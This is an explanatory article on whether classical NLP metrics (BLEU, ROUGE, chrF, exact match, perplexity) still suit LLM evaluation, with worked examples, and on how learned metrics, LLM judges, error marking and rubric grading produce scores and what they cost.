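# Are Traditional NLP Metrics Still Adequate for Evaluating Large Language Models?

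## Classical text metrics and what they stand in for

Automatic evaluation metrics are formulas that score computer-written text without anyone reading it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, have used a handful of them for decades: BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summaries, exact match and F1 for question answering, and perplexity for language models. These metrics are older than the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots. LLMs learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and a single LLM can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. Researchers disagree about whether the old metrics still track the quality of LLM output. Much of the disagreement is about what each formula counts and what its inventors wanted it to replace.

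### Why researchers wanted a cheap score

Researchers developed classical text metrics to replace human raters, or at least to use them less often. In the 2026 draft of their textbook chapter *Machine Translation*, Jurafsky and Martin describe a careful human evaluation, in which raters score each translation for adequacy (how much of the source's meaning survives) and fluency (how natural the result reads), for example from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100. Raters without translation expertise have trouble separating the two, so they need training. Even then, raters disagree and use the scale differently, so evaluators commonly drop the outlying raters and rescale the others' scores. A team has to repeat this process each time it wants to know whether a change to its system helped.

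Summaries were also slow to evaluate by hand. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a comparison of summarisation systems sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, would take over 3,000 hours of human effort. Human evaluation is still expensive. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) covers only 20 of the 119 English-language tasks in its test collection because the budget for human annotation was limited.

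A score that replaces human readers is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one actually cares about. Jurafsky and Martin call automatic metrics "temporary proxies", less accurate than people but good enough for testing possible improvements. Raschka writes more bluntly in *Evaluating Generative Large Language Models* that there is "ultimately no way around human quality judgments", and that the metrics exist because those judgements are expensive, tedious and hard to automate. On this view, a metric's role is limited to helping a team choose between versions of a system until the next proper evaluation.

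Most classical metrics also need a reference, which is a text, usually written by a person, that the output is compared with. Overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF count the words or characters that the output and the reference share.

### BLEU

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, in 2002 to score machine translation. The intuition is that a good translation will share words and phrases with a human translation of the same sentence. The units of comparison are n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, the precision is

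pₙ = (n-grams in the output that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the output)

The numerator is "clipped", meaning that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output consisting of the word "the" eleven times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains it twice, clipping lowers the precision to 2/11. With several references, the limit is the n-gram's highest count in any one of them.

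BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could score well by writing only the words most likely to match the reference. An output half as long as the reference has its score multiplied by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

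An example shows how the arithmetic works out. Take this reference:

"the meeting was moved to Friday because the chair was ill"

Suppose one system outputs the same sentence with "Monday" in place of "Friday". Its precision is 10/11 for single words, 8/10 for pairs, 6/9 for triples and 4/8 for four-word sequences, because every sequence containing "Monday" fails to match. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU is about 0.70.

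Another system writes "they postponed the meeting until Friday since the chairperson was sick", which is accurate if the meeting moved to a later day. It shares five words with the reference ("the" twice, "meeting", "Friday", "was") and one word pair, "the meeting". Its precisions are 5/11, 1/10, 0 and 0, so their geometric mean is zero and so is the BLEU score. The first sentence scores 0.70, even though anyone who acted on it would turn up on the wrong day.

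The example is unfair to BLEU in two ways. Many implementations "smooth" the formula by adding a small amount to empty counts, which lifts the paraphrase's score slightly above zero. More importantly, IBM's researchers built BLEU for whole test sets. The formula pools the counts from all sentences before dividing, and over thousands of sentences some runs of four words will match. The two meeting sentences prove that the ranking can go badly wrong on a single output, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

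BLEU's counts depend on how a program splits text into words. Jurafsky and Martin warn that scores from systems with different splitting conventions are impossible to compare, and they recommend software that enforces one convention.

### ROUGE and chrF

Lin built ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) for summaries, following BLEU's success in translation. The main change is in the denominator:

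ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the output also contains) / (all n-grams in the reference)

BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference, while ROUGE-N measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-N suits summarisation, where leaving out something important is a typical failure. With several references, Lin scores the output against each one and takes the highest score. On the meeting example, ROUGE-1 is 10/11 (0.91) for the sentence with the wrong day and 5/11 (0.45) for the paraphrase.

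ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

R = LCS / m, P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The parameter β sets the weight of recall R against precision P. Lin argues for this version with a small example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares one pair of adjacent words with the reference. ROUGE-L, with β at 1, gives the first output 0.75 and the second 0.5. This ranks them correctly, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

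DUC set β so high that only recall counted. Recall alone does not penalize padding, so an output that included every sentence of the source article would score very well. That was tolerable at DUC because the tasks set target lengths, which ranged from 10 to 400 words. Raschka notes that modern implementations report an F1 score, which weights recall and precision equally. A ROUGE score from 2004 and one from a recent paper may therefore measure different things.

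The third of these overlap metrics, chrF, came out in 2015, again for translation. It works on characters and ignores spaces, which makes it less sensitive to word-splitting and gives partial credit for related forms of a word. Let chrP be the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, averaged over all lengths from one to k, and chrR the share of the reference's that occur in the output. Then

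chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

usually with β = 2, which favours recall. Jurafsky and Martin call chrF the simplest and most robust metric for machine translation, and they point out that BLEU copes less well with languages whose words take many forms. In the meeting example "chairperson" now gets credit for containing "chair". With character runs of up to two (real evaluations use longer ones, up to about six), the sentence with the wrong day scores 0.92 and the paraphrase 0.69. The gap is narrower, but the order is still wrong.

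### Exact match and token F1

Question answering allowed for something simpler. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, released more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where the answer to every question is a stretch of text from the passage itself. They chose this format partly because such answers are easier to score than free-form ones. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, once the program has stripped out punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as unordered bags of words and computes

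P = shared words / words in the prediction, R = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The program takes the best F1 over all the reference answers to a question and averages over questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also ran the metrics on people. Each question had at least three answers from crowdworkers. They treated the second answer as the prediction and the others as references, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Exact match therefore marked nearly a quarter of the human answers wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to inessential extra words rather than real disagreement. For example, one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

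Human F1 on the SQuAD development set varied by type of answer. It was 93.9% for dates and 95.4% for names of people, but 88.3% for common noun phrases and 82.4% for verb phrases. Harder questions may explain some of the drop, but one would also expect it from a formula that works best when there is only one way to write the answer. Even the least constrained answers in SQuAD are short extracts from a text that everyone answering can see.

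The table applies all of these formulas to the two meeting sentences.

| Metric | Same sentence with "Monday" (wrong) | Paraphrase (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.70 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| chrF, runs of up to two characters | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Token F1, articles removed | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

Every metric that separates the two prefers the wrong one. Exact match treats them alike.

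### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no reference answer, and it does not score anything the model writes. It measures how well a language model predicts a text that already exists. Speech-recognition researchers introduced it in 1977 to describe how hard a recognition task was, and it went on to become the standard yardstick for language models. For a test text W of N words (or tokens, the word fragments that current models work with), it is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, adjusted for length:

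perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better. In the chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin explain perplexity with a toy language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives all three words equal probability has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text, as if it were choosing among three options at each step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each assigns "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.04096. Its perplexity on that text is the fifth root of the inverse of that probability, which is 1.89. For a realistic example, they trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, compared with 170 for the model that used the previous word and 109 for the one that used the previous two.

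The test text must not have been in the training data, and two models are comparable only if they have identical vocabularies. Both conditions were easy to meet when one laboratory trained all the models on one newspaper, but they are much harder to meet for commercial LLMs, because their makers train them on a large part of the public web and give each model family its own vocabulary.

Perplexity is a loose proxy for usefulness in an application. Jurafsky and Martin write that improvements in perplexity usually accompany better results on real tasks but do not guarantee them, and that one should confirm any improvement on the task itself. In the late 1990s, speech researchers were already reporting that perplexity was less closely linked to recognition errors than they had thought. Raschka's example, which uses made-up probabilities for a hypothetical model, shows one reason for caution.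 A correct but less familiar sentence about a fast black cat jumping over a dog has a perplexity of 2.419, compared with 1.043 for the stock sentence about the quick brown fox.

### How researchers test a metric

A metric is a useful proxy for human judgment only if its scores rise and fall with human ratings. To check this, researchers score the same outputs with both the metric and human raters, then compute how well the two sets of scores agree. A metric can look good on one agreement statistic and poor on another.

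The commonest is correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the paired scores (xᵢ from the metric, yᵢ from people, with means x̄ and ȳ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. A single dreadful system, far below the rest on both scales, can produce a high r even if the metric orders the remaining systems at random. Spearman's coefficient avoids some of this by applying the same formula to ranks. Kendall's τ looks at pairs of items: with C pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order and D pairs that they put in opposite orders,

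τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy expresses the same information more intuitively as C / (C + D), the share of pairs for which the metric picks the winner that people picked. If there are no ties, τ equals twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore sounds better than the equivalent τ of 0.5, but random guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5 on average.

Sometimes the verdicts are categories and not scores ("A is better", "B is better"). Raw agreement then misleads whenever one category dominates, because two raters who mostly say "A" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement one would expect by chance,

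κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If a person and an automatic judge compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80, their raw agreement is 80%, but κ also depends on how often each says "A". If each says it 70 times, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ is 0.52, which most people would call moderate. If each says it 90 times, chance agreement is 0.82 and κ is slightly negative, so the judge has done no better than someone who says "A" nine times out of ten without reading the answers.

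What the researchers are ranking matters just as much. To measure system-level agreement, they average each system's scores over a test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do. To measure segment-level agreement, they compare the rankings of individual outputs for the same input, such as two translations of one sentence. A metric can do well at the system level and poorly at the segment level because averaging reduces random error. If its errors on single outputs are random and independent, averaging over 1,000 of them shrinks the error by a factor of about 32.

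Averaging over many outputs reduces a metric's random errors but not its systematic ones. If one system tends to paraphrase and another tends to choose the words a reference writer would choose, BLEU scores will understate the paraphrasing system's quality in every batch, and a larger test set will make the biased estimate more precise without correcting it. System averages also don't help someone decide about a single output, such as whether to show it to a user.

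Lin validated his metric, ROUGE, at the system level by correlating average ROUGE scores with average human scores for the systems in three years of DUC data. For summaries of single documents, about 100 words long, the correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.76 in 2001 and 0.98 in 2002, and for ROUGE-2 it was 0.84 and 0.99. These correlations are high, but each rests on only 12 or 14 systems. Correlations were lower for summaries of several documents. On the 100-word version of that task in 2001, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.48 with one reference and 0.53 with three. With 14 systems, both values either fall short of statistical significance or only just reach it. Removing common words such as "the" and "of" before counting raised the correlation to 0.86. Lin suspected that the human scores were unstable, since people had judged only about 30 summaries per system.

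People who cite these results tend to omit that the human judges at DUC rated content coverage, not overall quality. The judges compared each system's summary with a single human-written one and marked how much of the human summary's content it covered. The high correlations are therefore evidence that word overlap with a reference tracks content overlap with a reference, but they don't cover readability or whether the other things in the summary were true.

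Human judgments are noisy too. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy found low agreement between the human judges in the 2001 DUC data and concluded that evaluations needed more reference summaries. When judges agree only weakly with each other, a metric's low correlation with any one of them may reflect their disagreement as much as a flaw in the metric.

### Closeness to the reference as a measure of quality

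All the overlap metrics assume that greater similarity to the reference indicates better output, an assumption that *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) spells out. It was reasonable in 2002, though it sounds naive when stated so plainly.

The weak systems of the time dropped words, scrambled their order and left phrases untranslated, so when an output differed from the reference, the most likely explanation was a mistake. Correct but unexpected paraphrases were rare by comparison. Consistent with this, Oliva and colleagues cite later work, from 2017, in which overlap metrics spotted poor systems fairly well but struggled to tell medium-quality from high-quality ones. The systems in a comparison also tended to be similar in design, so BLEU penalized legitimate variation about equally in all of them. The tasks were also narrow. A news sentence has many possible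 translations, but a professional translator's version is a sensible standard to compare them against.

More references help, up to a point. The meeting sentence has at least five places where a writer could choose between words, such as "moved" or "postponed" and "ill" or "sick". Three choices at each place give 243 versions, even without reordering the clauses. Four references, the most that DUC supplied, cannot cover them all, but they can make scores less arbitrary on average, which was enough to rank a dozen systems with large differences between them.

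The formulas don't restrict the metrics to these conditions, and people have used them far more widely. Oliva and colleagues point out that the inventors of most metrics designed and validated them for one task, and that the original validations used different data, correlation statistics and levels of analysis. A good result for ROUGE on news summaries in 2004 does not automatically transfer to dialogue, medical notes or the many other places where BLEU and ROUGE still appear.

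### What instruction tuning changed

The conditions changed most with instruction tuning, the further training that makes a language model follow requests and answer conversationally. A well-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with the help of people who wrote and ranked answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of public NLP datasets, and concluded that such datasets do not reflect how people use language models. The paper explained that the makers of public datasets had picked tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, summarisation and translation. It added that it is hard for such datasets to match the variety of what users type in.

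Even on older tasks, correct answers can score low when they are phrased conversationally. One SQuAD question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity". A model trained to reply in full sentences might correctly answer "Precipitation falls because of gravity". This answer scores 0 on exact match, and its token F1 is only 0.33 because just one of its five words is in the reference.

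Suppose the meeting sentence is now the reference for a translation task, and a model reproduces it word for word but opens with "Sure, here is the translation". Those five extra words lower the precisions to 11/16, 10/15, 9/14 and 8/13, and BLEU to 0.65. A perfect translation with a polite opening now ranks below the one that wrongly puts the meeting on Monday. ROUGE-1 recall stays at 1, and would do so even if the model added three more paragraphs. An evaluator can strip the opening before scoring or tell the model to leave it out, but the score then depends partly on how well the stripping works or how closely the model follows format instructions, which is a different skill from translating.

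Perplexity has a different problem. Instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting what an average web page would say next and towards giving the sort of answer people want. The model may get worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its perplexity, while becoming more useful. Perplexity still measures how well the model predicts the test text, but it has lost much of its value as a proxy for how well the model does what someone asks.

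Many requests have no natural reference answer. If someone asks for a tactful email to colleagues about the moved meeting, or for advice on whether to move it, good answers can differ in length, order, tone and content and share few phrases. An evaluator could have someone write one good email and compute ROUGE against it, but the score would mostly measure resemblance to that writer's habits. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with learned metrics, which are neural models trained on human ratings, and with LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to score or compare answers.

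## How learned metrics and LLM judges produce a score

Overlap metrics treat "ill" and "sick" as unrelated strings. The methods that have replaced them start from a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text which words and sentences have similar meanings. BERTScore uses the network to compare words. COMET and MetricX-25 use networks trained further on human ratings of translations. With an LLM judge, an evaluator writes instructions in plain language, and the model returns a score, a list of errors or a set of yes/no answers.

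### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) adapts the overlap metric to give partial credit for words that are similar but not identical. It uses BERT or a related language model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. These embeddings are contextual, so the word "chair" has different embeddings in a sentence about a meeting and a sentence about furniture. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

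The program then matches tokens greedily. For each of the m tokens xᵢ in the reference, it finds the most similar token in the output, and the average of these best similarities is the recall. Precision is the same calculation from the other side, starting with the n output tokens yⱼ:

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 combines the two in the same way as token F1.

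Suppose the reference is "chair was ill" and the output is "chairperson was sick today". With made-up similarities of 0.90 for "chair" and "chairperson", 0.95 for the two uses of "was" and 0.85 for "ill" and "sick", recall is 0.90. "Today" has no close counterpart in the reference. If its highest similarity to any reference word is 0.40, precision is 0.775 and F1 is 0.83. Token F1 for the same pair is 0.29.

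Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem they wanted to fix with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore is much less useful for detecting the wrong day in the meeting sentence. Ten of the eleven words are identical to the reference, so recall would stay near 0.9 even if "Monday" contributed nothing. It would probably contribute a good deal, since weekday names occur in the same contexts and tend to have similar embeddings.

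BERTScore needs a reference and a pretrained model but no human ratings, so it isn't a learned metric in the strict sense, although Zhang and colleagues did use ratings from 2016 to choose which layer of each network to take the embeddings from. It also takes little computing time. On a single consumer graphics card, it scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for a common BLEU program.

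BERTScore results are reproducible as long as everyone uses the same settings. The choice of model and layer changes the scores. So does an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more, based on how often each word occurs in the test set's references. Raw scores also fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling doesn't change which system ranks first, but readers can't interpret a paper's scores without knowing whether they were rescaled.

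### COMET and MetricX-25

BERTScore's last step is a fixed formula. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) replaced the formula with a small network trained on human ratings to turn embeddings into a score. It also added the source sentence, which BLEU and BERTScore don't use, to the input.

The main version of COMET works as follows. An encoder, a language model pretrained on many languages, processes the source, the output and the reference separately. Averaging the token embeddings of each text gives three vectors: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference. COMET joins these into one long vector:

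[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and the last two terms are the sizes of the differences between corresponding numbers. These terms make it easier to detect where the output differs from the source or the reference. The long vector goes into a regression head, a small network that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the head and the encoder to reduce the squared difference between that number and the human rating. Rei and colleagues also tried a variant that learns from pairs of translations by pulling the better one closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

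The meaning of a COMET score therefore depends on the ratings used to train the model. Rei and colleagues trained one model on about 173,000 examples to predict how much editing a translation would need, and another on 12,000 customer-support messages in which trained annotators marked the errors. Later versions rely mostly on ratings from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose competitions, called shared tasks, supply most of the public data.

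MetricX-25, Google's metric, has the same basic parts but a much larger network. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built it by adding a regression head to Gemma 3, an open-weight LLM with 12 billion parameters. The input is a single text containing the source, the reference, the translation, the names of the languages and the type of score wanted. In their sample input, the target language is "English (United Kingdom)", the reference has "draught" and the translation has "draft". Without the country, the input would not show that the spelling matters.

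WMT's ratings come from three protocols. In direct assessment (DA), raters who are mostly not experts give each translation a number from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error and its severity, and the points add up, so lower is better. Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two: expert raters mark the errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. DA scores cover nearly 50 language pairs and MQM scores only seven, so Juraska and colleagues trained in two stages:

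1. The model learned from standardised DA scores from 2015 to 2023, seeing the reference but not the source.
2. It continued on an equal mix of MQM and DA scores, with the source always present and the reference sometimes left out. A label in the input told it which type of score to predict.

The second training stage gave priority to the source because the MQM raters worked from the source without seeing a reference. Both stages also included some artificial examples, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Real systems rarely produce such output, so the model would not otherwise learn to penalize it.

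MetricX-25 works with or without a reference, whereas COMET's developers released a separate reference-free version, COMETKiwi, which receives only the source and the output. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024) points out that this input doesn't specify the target language, so COMETKiwi cannot distinguish a good Ukrainian translation from a good Russian one when the user asked for Russian. MetricX-25's input does include the language names.

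Training a learned metric takes far more computation than scoring with it. Each MetricX-25 training run used 64 of Google's TPU chips, with 10,000 steps of 128 examples in each stage. Those figures don't include the human rating behind the data, which took a decade. Scoring with a 12-billion-parameter model still requires far better hardware than BLEU does, since BLEU runs on any laptop.

A learned metric's scores can change with the version of the software that runs it, even when its weights stay the same. Zouhar and colleagues ran the same COMET weights on the same English–Chinese translations with two versions of the COMET software and got 0.911 from the old one and 0.862 from the new one. On English–German, the old version gave the lower score, 0.796 against 0.837. A user with an outdated copy of Python would get the old version automatically. Halving the numerical precision of the calculation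 made almost no difference and roughly halved the running time on English–German. Reducing the precision to eight bits raised the average English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but cut the share of system pairs that COMET ranked as people did from 0.885 to 0.385, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Zouhar and colleagues released a tool, sacreCOMET, that prints the exact configuration so that researchers can report it.

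The training data also affect the scale of the scores. Average human ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, partly because systems of different quality entered in different years. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German data and retrained COMET, its average score for the same English–German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A COMET score of 0.80 therefore doesn't indicate the same quality across language pairs or versions of COMET.

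### Prompting a model for a score

An LLM judge needs no special training. The evaluator writes a prompt and pastes in the text to judge. G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, designed around OpenAI's GPT models, shows the usual parts of such a prompt. When the task is to rate the coherence of a news summary, the prompt contains

- an introduction, which explains that the judge will see one summary of a news article and has to rate it on one quality
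- the criterion and its scale, here coherence from 1 to 5, with a definition (a coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence and isn't a heap of related facts)
- evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order
- the article and the summary
- a form with a blank for the score.

Liu and colleagues had the model write the evaluation steps once for each criterion, because writing them by hand for every task takes time. The prompt contains no reference summary.

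Two problems appeared when they simply took the number that the model wrote. One score, often 3, tended to dominate, and the models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model gives a summary a probability of 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the summary's final score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. Another summary with probabilities of 0.3 for 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.1 for 5 gets 3.8. Using only the most likely score would give both summaries a 4.

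These probabilities were not available from GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for the score 20 times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to 1. For the summary that deserves 4.2, the standard error with 20 samples is about 0.13, so one run might give 4.1 and the next 4.3. A difference of that size between two summaries means little, but these random errors average out over a large test set.

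A judge can also compare an answer with a reference. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) adapts G-Eval to do this, scoring answers from 0 (unrelated to the reference) to 4 (completely accurate and a perfect match). This is useful when a question has one right answer that can be worded in many ways, such as "Precipitation falls because of gravity". For open-ended requests, like ROUGE, this approach assumes that a good answer resembles the reference, although the judge compares meaning and style rather than words.

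Many evaluators prefer to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), GPT-4o rates both answers from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25 and may not give them the same score. The paper uses these ratings to compute a win rate, the share of questions on which one system beats the other. Because ties are forbidden, even two identical answers produce a winner. The prompt also tells GPT-4o not to favour the longer answer or be swayed by the order of the two, biases that researchers have tested by altering the judging setup.

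With pairwise comparisons, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Scoring ten systems on 500 questions one answer at a time takes 5,000 calls to the judge. Comparing every pair of systems takes 22,500, or 45,000 if the evaluator runs each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. Comparing each system with one fixed opponent takes 5,000 (10,000 in both orders), but the win rate then depends on the choice of opponent.

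### Marking individual errors

A score of 4.2 doesn't tell a translator what to fix. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) has GPT-4 do the job of an MQM annotator instead. A fixed prompt with three worked examples asks it to mark each stretch of text that contains an error, called an error span, and to classify the error. There is no reference. A program then adds up the points, usually

penalty = 1 × (minor errors) + 5 × (major errors)

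A translation with two minor errors and one major one has a penalty of 7. Some versions add a third level for critical errors, which Rei and colleagues gave 10 points in the COMET data.

If the judge marks "Monday" in the meeting sentence as a major mistranslation, the penalty is 5. If it finds nothing worse in the paraphrase than a slightly stiff "chairperson", the penalty is at most 1. This is the first score so far that clearly ranks the two sentences correctly, provided that the judge detects the wrong day and calls it major. But the prompt that Juraska and colleagues use for GemSpanEval, a model they trained to mark errors, defines a major error as one that disrupts the flow of the text and a minor error as one that neither disrupts the flow nor hinders comprehension. "The meeting was moved to Monday" flows well and is easy to understand, so a judge that applied these definitions literally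 could call the error minor.

The judge's list of errors also needs some cleaning up before it becomes a score. In one set of English–German annotations, Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the error spans, often a comma or a short common word, occurred more than once in the text, so they trained GemSpanEval to quote the neighbouring words as well. An omission has no span in the translation, so the judge has to mark it in the source. Judges also report errors in phrases that the translation doesn't contain. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) deletes these automatically, along with errors that the judge has listed twice at different severities. On Czech–German translations, its filter removed 50.4% of the errors reported by Qwen3, a small open-weight model, and 6.9% of those reported by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

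The judge can annotate one translation per call or several translations of the same sentence side by side. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Beyond Prompts* and found that single translations work better for diagnosing one system and side-by-side calls work better for ranking several. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) ask the judge only for a score, without errors or an explanation, and put up to 20 segments in one call to save money. Asking only for a score gives up the main advantage of error marking, which is that a person can check the list of errors.

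### Grading with a rubric

MQM suits translation because the output should have the same meaning as the source. For medical advice or a research report, evaluators increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a judge decide which ones the answer meets. The best-known example is HealthBench, released by Arora and colleagues in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 different criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

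*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule, with GPT-4 as the judge:

score = (points of all criteria that apply to the answer) / (sum of all positive points available)

The same rule can score the tactful email about the moved meeting, which had no sensible reference. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the new day and 3 for apologising for the short notice, and subtracts 4 for revealing details of the chair's illness. An email that gives the day, omits the apology and describes the illness scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8, or 0.125. An email that only describes the illness scores −0.5. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single conversations, averages all conversations with equal weight, and raises the final average to 0 if it is negative.

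Because the total is divided by the positive points available, the same penalty lowers the score more when there are fewer of them. This email has 8 positive points available, so the 4-point penalty takes away half of the full score. In a conversation with 40, an equally serious mistake would take away a tenth.

Benchmarks from 2026 mostly keep the yes/no decisions but differ in how they turn them into a score. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI agents that research practical questions online, has no penalties and reports the share of the total weight that an answer earns. Its judge accepts different wording and approximate numbers where the rubric allows them. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs rubric writers to turn every prohibition into a positive statement that begins "The response does not". With the email rubric rewritten this way and its weights unchanged, the email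 would earn 5 of 12 points, or 0.42, compared with 0.125 under HealthBench's rule. A blank reply would earn 4 of 12 for not mentioning the illness, compared with zero under HealthBench's rule. Scores from two rubric benchmarks can therefore differ a great deal even if the judges agree on every criterion.

In finance, *ICBCBench* (2026) departs from the yes/no pattern. Experts draft a 100-point rubric for each report, GPT-5.4 refines it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a graded score on each of 12 to 16 sub-dimensions. Grading allows partial credit, but it also requires distinguishing a 6 from a 7, which yes/no criteria avoid.

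*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) asks the experts who write its criteria to test one thing per criterion, to put each fact in only one criterion so that a single mistake doesn't count twice, and to include everything the judge needs in the text of the criterion. "Names the correct capital" breaks the last rule because it doesn't say which city that is. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists several benchmarks of this kind, including one for finance with 15,656 criteria for 928 tasks, or about 17 per task. Models can write criteria much more cheaply than experts, but in one study the survey cites, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the judge's accuracy by about 27%.

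The judge's share of the cost depends on how many criteria each call covers. With one criterion per call, grading a single system on HealthBench takes at least 48,562 calls. The judge in *CoCA* (2026) marks all the criteria for an answer in one call, which would need 5,000 calls on HealthBench. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* asks the judge about each criterion six times, using different wordings with the same meaning, to test how much the verdict depends on the phrasing.

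### What judges cost and what happens when the model changes

Popov and colleagues calculated what it would cost to have either a person or an LLM, using a prompt they had designed for it, mark the errors in 10,000 English–Russian translations once.

| Annotator | Cost per 10,000 translations |
|---|---|
| Professional linguist | $48,920 |
| Fluent bilingual without translation training | $6,500 to $6,865 |
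| Three LLMs, with one merging their reports | $1,720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $385 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $345 |
| GPT-5.4 | $85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $20 |

The linguists needed about 21 minutes per translation. Their cost works out at less than $14 an hour, so the cost gap between linguists and LLMs would be wider where linguists earn more. The LLM prices are for one call per translation, except in the merged setup. Repeating the judgement multiplies these prices. GEMBA-MQM's second version averages ten runs, and G-Eval with sampling needs 20 outputs per score. Even with that many repetitions, the cheaper models cost far less than a linguist.

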